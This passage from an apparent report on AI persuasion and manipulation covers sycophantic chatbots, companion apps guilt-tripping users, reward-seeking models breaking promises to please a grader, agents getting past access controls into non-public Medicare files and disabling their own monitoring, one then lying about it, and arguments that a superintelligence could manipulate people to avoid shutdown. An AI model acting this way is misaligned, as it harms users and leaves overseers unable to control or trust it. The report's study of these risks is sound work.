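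The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these people might have had a crisis anyway, and the cases can't show how much of the harm came from training on approval. The link between that training and ChatGPT's flattery is better established, because OpenAI identified it in its own investigation.

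Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted this behaviour. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointing out that the company's published rules for its models had a whole section against sycophancy. If a company can't tell before release that its model breaks its own rules, even sincere promises about how the model will behave provide little assurance.

### Looking for lost judgement in real conversations

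*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to leave Claude moral judgements and personal decisions that the user should make. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases of this kind.

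Claude seldom made things up in these conversations. More often, a user suspected something, such as that relatives were spying on them, and Claude's agreement encouraged the user to suspect more. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't seem to reflect their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then told Claude they regretted it.

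The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and so did those in which users had adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it.

This is what one would expect if people reward replies that weaken their judgement, but it doesn't show that training on approval made Claude write them. Sharma and colleagues tested part of that link with a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer and helps to train chatbots. Choosing the reply it rated highest from as many as 32 didn't make harmful replies much more or less common, so the preference model neither taught Claude to take over people's decisions nor discouraged it from doing so.

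### Companion apps

The makers of companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, have a more direct reason to influence users. Many earn money from subscriptions and adverts, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded when a user, played by GPT-4o, said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion tried to delay the user with guilt, a teasing hint about something they would miss, or a similar tactic.

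They then tried these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The tactics increased people's engagement after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. Engagement rose without any benefit to the user, and the company may not benefit for long either, since the tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app.

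The study doesn't show where the tactics came from. A company could have trained its model on engagement or told it to keep people talking, or the model could have copied clingy characters from fiction. Williams and colleagues cite an interview with the head of Replika, one of the six apps, as evidence that developers already retrain chatbots on feedback from real users. That makes training a plausible source, but it doesn't prove that Replika's companions learned guilt trips this way.

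Users describe similar behaviour. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, one woman said her companion kept asking her to reassure it that she loved it. But companions may be less addictive than such stories suggest. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) reports that the evidence on users' well-being is also mixed.

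### Models that learn to please their grader

Much of today's training uses an automated grader to score the model's work. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained some copies on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and others on documents stating the opposite. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

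A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

The experiment used unreleased models and involved no attempt to influence a user. It is relevant because a chatbot may be graded by users clicking a thumbs-up button, or by a model that predicts those clicks. A model that had learned to seek its grader's approval in general might then flatter people without having learned flattery separately. It might also behave well in a safety test because it predicted that the test would reward good behaviour. This is an inference from coding tasks, and nobody has yet tested it on conversations like Joan's.

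### What memory adds

User records could make this kind of training more dangerous by showing which approach works on which person. If a company stored Joan's ratings with her chats, a model trained on them could learn that people like her give in to reassurance late at night, while people like her sister give in to guilt. Paid evaluators are harder to exploit individually because the model usually knows nothing about them and can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general.

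Models have learned to target people in this way in simulations, but there is no public evidence that a deployed assistant has done so. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) observed a cruder effect in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They gave 14 models messages from invented users, designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

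Not every model reacts this way. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles didn't make Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, and that information about the user didn't make GPT 5.1 more so. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence of a broad effect.

There is also little sign that models find each person's weakness. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models answered the same question for people with different profiles. Only 5.5% of the sycophancy was specific to a small share of the profiles, and most appeared regardless of which profile the model had. A profile seems mainly to make a model more agreeable, without helping it work out how to influence that person.

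### Does approval track benefit?

Developers have a good reason to train on approval, because people often like an answer because it helped them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human judgements of the kind companies use in training. In the dataset with the strongest preference for agreement, people chose the more agreeable of two replies 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, with ties making up the rest. In the dataset with the weakest preference, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often largest when the user was right and the model should have agreed.

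These averages hide some worrying exceptions. Among votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the gap was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship. A model can also learn to exploit exceptions that barely affect the average. In the simulation where 2% of users were gameable, approval was a good guide for the other 98%, but the model still learned to harm the 2%.

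Companies can replace users' ratings with an AI judge, but the judge may have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write marking instructions for qualities such as supportiveness. For "social harmony", Claude instructed the judge to reward replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers chose 20 qualities that seemed likely to cause this problem and trained a small model to show either more or less of each. The model's average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% when the judge rewarded the quality and 36.9% when it rewarded the opposite.

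### What the companies have changed

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let behavioural problems block a launch, even if users liked the new model. Outside researchers found that GPT-5 handled mental health crises better than GPT-4o. But the commercial pressure that had favoured the flattering version remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

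Anthropic has changed its training too. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal advice, rising to 25% when they asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality. Claude was more likely to give in when users argued with it. For the new training, the company wrote artificial relationship conversations in which users push back, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against its written principles. In a test that continued real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships. Anthropic says it changed many other things between the two models, so it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training.

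Outsiders can test a public chatbot for general flattery, as the Meta researchers did with their competitors' models, but targeted manipulation is much harder for them to find. Williams and colleagues argue that a tester needs conversations like those the model was trained on, because other conversations may not trigger the behaviour. For a chatbot trained on its users' feedback, those conversations are the users' private chats. The company can search them, but an independent inspector could do so only by reading what people like Joan had told the assistant in confidence.

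## The argument that a superintelligent system could steer people at will

The chatbots described so far changed some people's minds or choices some of the time. Some writers think a superintelligence could get almost anyone to do almost anything. The best-known source of this idea is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to the book, lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which the AI could use to escape human control, win support and get people to act as it wants. An AI that started without social skills could build them for itself if it were good enough at AI research.

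With the records added, the argument looks like this:

1. A superintelligence would understand people, and predict what they will do, better than any human can.
2. It would hold detailed records about them.
3. It could talk to millions of them at once.
4. It would have a reason to influence them.
5. A system with these advantages could get most people to do most of what it wanted.

Therefore, it could steer people at will.

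People who make the argument often leave the last premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Understanding something doesn't guarantee the ability to control it, just as a meteorologist can understand a storm better than anyone and still be unable to move it.

"At will" is also ambiguous. Steering one person at will would mean getting them to take out a particular loan, for example, even if they had decided against it. Steering a population would only mean changing the behaviour of enough people, whoever they are, to win a vote or sell a product. This is much easier, and a system could do it while failing to influence most of the people it talked to.

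### Records, reach and motive

The premises about records and reach are already close to true of the largest chatbot companies. But the chatbot that looked for chances to mention basic income showed that being able to talk to people doesn't guarantee their attention. In the contest between AI and champion debaters, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues say would be hard to reproduce outside a paid study. Influencing millions of people secretly is also hard, because any one of them could expose it by publishing a strange reply.

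Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent system would have a motive to steer people rests on two ideas, which the German university KIT describes in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence largely doesn't determine its final goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. An AI designed to cure malaria and an AI designed to win at chess would both be less likely to achieve their goals if people switched them off, so both would have a reason to persuade people not to.

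This assumes that the system pursues its goal single-mindedly. Developers might manage to build one that doesn't, or one whose goals include not manipulating people. But the premise could be true even then, because the operator may have its own motive, such as selling loans or winning an election. Training on users' approval can also reward manipulation that nobody intended.

### How well anyone can predict a life

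The premise about prediction is easier to test. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), 160 teams tried to predict what had happened to American families by the time their child was 15. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also saw the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest.

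The researchers scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the family's material hardship, but only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent's job loss. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests the problem wasn't a poor choice of method.

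A superintelligence would have better methods, but Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, explain why these could solve only part of the problem. They divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error measures how much outcomes vary among people whose records are identical. Learning error measures how far the prediction is from the average outcome for those people. Suppose 100 nine-year-olds have identical records, and at 15 half of them have a grade average of 2.0 and half have 4.0. The best possible prediction is 3.0, which is wrong by a full point for every child. A superintelligence could reduce the learning error to almost nothing, but it could reduce the irreducible error only by getting more information about each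 person.

To find out where irreducible error comes from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. One girl did badly at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed, both after the data for the predictions had been collected. Another girl did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when she was small, which no survey question had covered. A system with ten years of a family's messages might have had data on the neighbour's help, but not on the father's later death.

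Much larger records don't remove the problem. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch adults would have a child in the next three years. Some used government registers covering nearly six million people. Of the people the best register model predicted would have a child, 55% did, and the model identified 64% of everyone who had one. For the best model based on a survey of 1,382 people, these figures were 91% and 66%. Births were more common among the people surveyed, which favours the survey model, but the registers still did no better after the researchers adjusted for this. Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they planned to have a child. An assistant that can ask Joan about her plans may therefore learn more than an agency that holds all her official records.

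Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well a perfectly informed model could do, given the role of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. The best survey model scored 0.76, and the estimated limit was between 0.86 and 0.94. A better system could therefore beat the survey model, but it would still make mistakes. The true limit is probably lower, because chance also affects whether people find a partner or lose a job.

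Some outcomes are easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models made these predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958 about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did. Lundberg and colleagues, though generally pessimistic about prediction, also suggest that predictions over very short periods, such as a day, may be more feasible. If a lender can predict whether Joan will click "accept" tonight, it doesn't need to predict her circumstances in six years.

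### Simulated people

Newer systems use a language model to imitate a particular person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview and survey answers and asked it to answer other questions from a large social survey as that person would.

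| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, sex and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same people, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulation matched people's answers nearly as often as people matched their own when asked again. But guessing the most common answer achieves most of that accuracy. The simulation also didn't need much detail about each person. When the researchers removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

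The simulations were worse at predicting what people did. When participants played games in which they decided how to share or invest real money, the simulations predicted their choices no better than assuming everyone would make the average choice. Adding the interviews and surveys didn't help.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got weaker results even for opinions. They built simulations from people's answers to over 500 questions, then gave the people and their simulations 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's responses and the simulation's averaged only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. On a measure of how close the answers were, the simulations scored 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for simulations given only demographic facts and 62.9% for random answers.

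Park and colleagues used a newer model, which may partly explain the difference. Their main test also predicted survey answers from similar material, whereas Peng and colleagues often put people in unfamiliar situations. Someone trying to manipulate Joan would often face the harder task of predicting how she would react to an offer she had never received before.

Other researchers train models on what people did in past experiments. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes two such models, Centaur and SOCRATES. In studies it was not trained on, SOCRATES matched the overall spread of people's responses 26% better than the model it was built from. Predicting that spread would be more useful for steering a population than for steering an individual such as Joan.

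### Influence without accurate prediction

A system could influence people without predicting their behaviour, by trying something, observing what happens and adjusting. A thermostat similarly keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature and turning the heating on or off, with no need to forecast the weather. The system could try ten versions of a loan offer on 1,000 users each and send the most successful one to everybody else, even if it couldn't explain why that version worked.

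The system could also keep trying with one person. Suppose each approach has a 5% chance of persuading Joan to take the loan. If the attempts were independent, 45 of them would give it a 90% chance of success, and at one a week this would take less than a year. But they probably wouldn't be independent. If Joan has ignored 20 offers, she may be someone who never borrows money, and the 21st is less likely to work than the first. She may also get annoyed and stop using the assistant.

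The method also depends on feedback. A lender finds out at once whether Joan clicked, but a campaign can't see how she voted. If the result takes years to appear, other events will have affected it too, and it will be hard to separate their effects from that of the system's message.

A system would get faster feedback by practising on simulated people. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Slightly super persuasion will do* is otherwise somewhat sceptical of superhuman persuasion, but thinks that trying out scenarios on a simulated person and repeating what works ought to succeed. Park and colleagues' results give this some support. Their simulations exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments, typically by a factor of about five, but were mostly right about which effects were larger. Five experiments are too few to show that practising on simulations would work for persuasion.

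An assistant can also make people more predictable. Lives are hard to forecast partly because they depend on later events, some of which an assistant can cause. If it books Joan's appointments and chooses which messages to show her first, it doesn't have to predict where she will be on Tuesday or what she will read there.

### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

Even perfect feedback wouldn't help if no message could change Joan's mind. Sceptics can point out that today's AI seems to beat human debaters mainly by saying more, and a person can read only so much. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's average effect had also fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Even immediately after the conversations, it had won over only 48% of the people who initially opposed its position.

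People also often influence each other with more than words. *Levels of superpersuasion*, an online essay, notes that a car salesman can offer a test drive and an employer can offer money and status. If most persuasion works like this, an AI that can only talk may have limited influence.

Believers can reply that the best human persuaders are a poor guide to what is possible. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of their 275 human persuaders separately, and the best moved people by 9.9 points. A test of humans alone might have suggested a ceiling of about ten points, but the AI averaged 13.9. The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give away some of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7p more. The essay on superpersuasion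 adds that a few charismatic leaders have persuaded people to devote their lives to a cause, an effect that a 14-minute experiment would not reveal.

An AI might also be able to pay people, or recruit charismatic humans to speak for it. *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, another LessWrong discussion, includes the claim that bribery and blackmail work better than any argument, and that an AI could discover everyone's secrets. Blackmail is coercion rather than persuasion, and the distinction matters for choosing safeguards. Keeping Joan's messages away from a system would make her much harder to blackmail, even if it barely protected her from persuasion.

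Measurements on current models can't settle this. Persuasive power might level off just above today's AI or keep rising with ability, and the results so far fit both possibilities because nobody has been able to test anything more capable. No ethics board would let researchers test whether an AI could talk someone into ruining their life. Researchers could learn more by repeating the contest with each new generation of models, holding the AI to human length and speed. If the AI started to beat the debaters with the same number of words, its skill would be growing as well as its output.

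The evidence better supports the weaker reading of "at will", in which a system influences enough people to change an overall result. No evidence so far shows that a system could make a particular person take any chosen action, but nothing rules this out for a superintelligence.

### Surveillance as protection

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom also considers whether powerful surveillance might save civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are hard to make. If people could have made them from glass, metal and a battery, many cities would probably have been destroyed by now.

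Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

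If a black ball let anyone destroy a city, the usual defences might fail. Governments can't make people forget an invention or remove every battery from circulation, and punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, or over 8,000 people worldwide. The police would have to notice their preparations and step in before they finished.

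Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" that could do this. Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a human officer watches the feed and can speak to the wearer through the tag or send the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, governments might need to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused.

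### Objections and replies

Bostrom acknowledges many of the dangers. A despot could use such a system to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to leave unpopular people nowhere to hide. People who thought everything they said was recorded might become guarded and conventional, as some people in Xinjiang did under far less complete surveillance. Even if the system were left switched off, a later government could switch it on, a danger Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

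*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the premises by arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development doesn't have to continue. Bostrom's answer to the first point is that one such person is enough if the technology is sufficiently destructive. On the second, he favours delaying dangerous technologies but doubts that delay can protect the world permanently.

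False alarms are another problem. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent people. To stay within that limit, the system could wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000. Watching someone assemble a bomb is easier than predicting how their life will go, but a biology student and a terrorist might handle much the same equipment.

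Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" to reduce the risk of tyranny. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information they needed. Bostrom also argues that a carefully designed system built in calm times might prevent a government from building a worse one in a panic. This could be true, but a government that wanted the system for bad reasons could make the same argument.

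A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that Bostrom considers mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology appears, whereas some critics treat the Panopticon as a proposal. Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether to build it, and told a TED audience that mass surveillance and global governance had "huge downsides and indeed massive risks", according to Futurism's *Big Brother*. But his paper concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis is a reason to favour stronger surveillance, and that the reason strengthens as the hypothesis becomes more likely. Nobody knows how likely the hypothesis is, or how to compare that likelihood with the chance of a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

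Bostrom's work on superintelligence also conflicts with his work on the Panopticon. A superintelligence that ran the Panopticon would fully meet the premises about records and reach, because it would have the most detailed records in history and a way to speak to every person on Earth. Everyone would have to trust it unless outsiders could check that structured transparency worked as promised.

### Agents that go beyond their access

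Such a system would have to stay within the access people gave it, and today's AI agents sometimes don't. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files as well as public ones. The agent was working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026), and got past controls meant to block it, according to *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (Open Magazine, 2026).

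Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials were furious that OpenAI took months to tell them, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI then described two more in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

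These cases don't show how often agents exceed their access, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and outsiders don't know how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. They also don't show that any agent wanted power, since the Medicare agent may only have been trying to finish its research. But if an agent can get past a barrier for such an ordinary reason, a list of the records it is allowed to read doesn't guarantee that it will read only those. Australia had put a technical limit on its portal and apparently didn't learn that the limit had failed until OpenAI disclosed it.

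## Europe's ban on manipulative AI and the problem of measuring manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, bans a short list of AI practices. The first two are manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Joan would benefit from these bans even without a contract or a promise from the company. But a regulator would have to prove that the company had broken them, which is difficult because the offence takes place partly in the victim's mind.

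### The conditions of the two bans

The ban on manipulation covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system, provided that four conditions hold.

1. Technique: the system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. Distortion: the aim or the effect is to change people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
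3. Causation: people therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. Harm: this causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended any manipulation. The word "purposefully" suggests otherwise, but the second condition covers effects as well as aims. This matters for chatbots that learn to manipulate from users' approval, because their makers may not have intended this.

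The second ban is on exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". A regulator doesn't have to prove that the system used a manipulative technique or impaired anyone's ability to decide. But the system must still materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of an AI system that targets older people with scams. Its examples for the first ban include chatbots that promote self-harm.

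The Act's preamble defines significant harm as a sufficiently serious effect on someone's physical or psychological health or their finances, and says that such harm can build up over time. It adds that lawful, ordinary advertising is not in itself manipulation. The threshold is high for good reason, since without it the ban might cover a charity's guilt-inducing appeal or the countdown clock on a hotel website, and officials would have to judge a vast amount of everyday persuasion. However, it also means that the Act permits failed attempts at manipulation and successful ones that do little damage.

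### A lonely user and a subscription

Suppose Joan lives in Dublin, her marriage has ended, and she talks to the free version of an AI assistant most evenings. Her chat history shows that she feels worst on Sunday nights. One Sunday the assistant tells her how much it has enjoyed getting to know her. It then falsely claims that it will forget her on Friday unless she takes out a subscription at €30 a month, and she subscribes.

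The technique is the easiest condition to prove, because the chat log contains a false statement. The case would be much weaker if everything the assistant said were true and it had only chosen when to make the offer. Joan would have seen the offer but not why it came on a Sunday, and lawyers could argue for years about whether timing alone is a manipulative technique.

To prove distortion, a regulator could look for emails in which managers discuss exploiting loneliness. If the model learned on its own which messages sell subscriptions, such emails may not exist. The regulator would then have to show that the message impaired Joan's ability to decide, and Joan might insist that she knew exactly what she was doing.

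Causation is even harder to establish, because nobody can rerun that Sunday without the message. The company's records might show the message's average effect. Suppose 4% of lonely users subscribe after a plain offer and 10% after the Sunday message. If the message deterred nobody who would have subscribed after the plain offer, about six in ten of those who subscribed after the message did so because of it, but the records don't show whether Joan was one of them. The averages might still be enough, because the ban also protects groups, but they exist only if the company ran the comparison and kept the results.

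The case would most likely fail on the requirement to show significant harm. Joan loses €360 a year, which most people with a job would call annoying rather than significant. A regulator could add up the losses of everyone who subscribed for the same reason, which would come to €36 million a year for 100,000 people. The courts would have to decide whether many small losses amount to significant harm to a group. The regulator could also argue that the assistant had deepened Joan's isolation, but this would take months of evidence, and she was lonely before she subscribed.

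Under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, the regulator would not have to argue about the assistant's technique, but loneliness may not count as a "specific social situation". The preamble's examples are people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities. If Joan were 85, the regulator could rely on her age, but would have to show that the assistant had exploited a weakness due to it, and would still have to prove significant harm.

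European consumer law, which the Act leaves in place, would probably help Joan more. It forbids traders from misleading people into buying things and does not require significant harm, so the lie about Friday might be enough to break it. Article 5 is more useful in more serious cases, such as a chatbot that talks a user into self-harm.

### The bans that touch surveillance

Other parts of Article 5 restrict what people may do with records. They ban social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. They also ban indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases, and using people's faces or other biometric data to infer things like their politics or religion. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's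 emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling someone or assessing their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Much of Xinjiang's platform would probably be illegal under this rule, since owning a new phone or avoiding the neighbours is not a fact linked to a crime. But a police force might get round the ban by adding one relevant fact to a profile.

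Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to find missing people and certain victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. They need permission from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. This ban doesn't cover searches of recorded footage.

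None of these bans applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency in an EU country could therefore build a system that would be illegal for the local police. National law and human rights law would still apply to it, but the AI Act's inspectors would have no authority over it.

### Fines, inspectors and the changes of 2026

A company that breaks an Article 5 ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. Anyone can complain to a regulator, including people the system hasn't affected. No regulator appears to have fined anyone under Article 5 so far.

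One reason may be that, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The guidelines also say that if a chatbot is reasonably likely to manipulate people and cause significant harm, its provider should take "effective and verifiable measures" before release to prevent this, such as safer design and more control for users. But the guidelines aren't binding, and lacking safeguards is not in itself an offence under the manipulation ban.

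*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 5's manipulation bans unchanged but added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These took effect on 2 December 2026. A company breaks them if it releases a system meant for this purpose, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. An inspector can test the system and examine its safeguards without having to prove that anyone was harmed or decided differently. The manipulation bans would be much easier to enforce if they worked this way, but a manipulative sentence is far harder to recognise than a forbidden image.

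The same law changed who would handle Joan's complaint. If one company built both her assistant and the model behind it, the case now goes to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. If a start-up built the assistant on another company's model, the Irish authorities would usually handle it. The AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, and order it to explain its systems and preserve data. These powers would help with the Sunday message, because the company holds the best evidence about it.

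### The Code of Practice and the companies' own thresholds

Article 5 covers AI systems that people sell or use, while separate rules cover the general-purpose models those systems are built on. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates them has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

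Companies can show that they follow the rules for models by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must assess four risks from the most powerful models: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They have to test for each risk and decide in advance how much of it they would accept. The Code covers manipulation that is aimed at important decision-makers or happens on a large scale, as when a model could shift the votes of a million people. It is especially concerned with personalised targeting and long conversations in which people can't detect the influence.

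Google DeepMind also has a threshold for manipulation in its safety rules, the Frontier Safety Framework. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes it as an "exploratory" critical capability level. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. King does not specify how many people a model would have to influence, or by how much. In November 2025, Google judged that its Gemini 3 Pro model had not reached the level.

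OpenAI once had a similar threshold and dropped it. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, saying it would address the risk through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The revised framework was for severe harms that are measurable and either sudden or irreversible. Persuasion fits this poorly because its harms often build up gradually. But gradual harms can still become large, and outsiders lost a published threshold at which OpenAI had promised to act.

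Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion in its 2024 and 2025 versions. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include. Anthropic instead forbids customers to use its models for influence campaigns and election interference. Companies revise these documents often, so they can add or remove a threshold between one model and the next. But all three companies have signed the Code, so OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to assess manipulation for their European releases even if their own frameworks leave it out.

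### How DeepMind tested for manipulation

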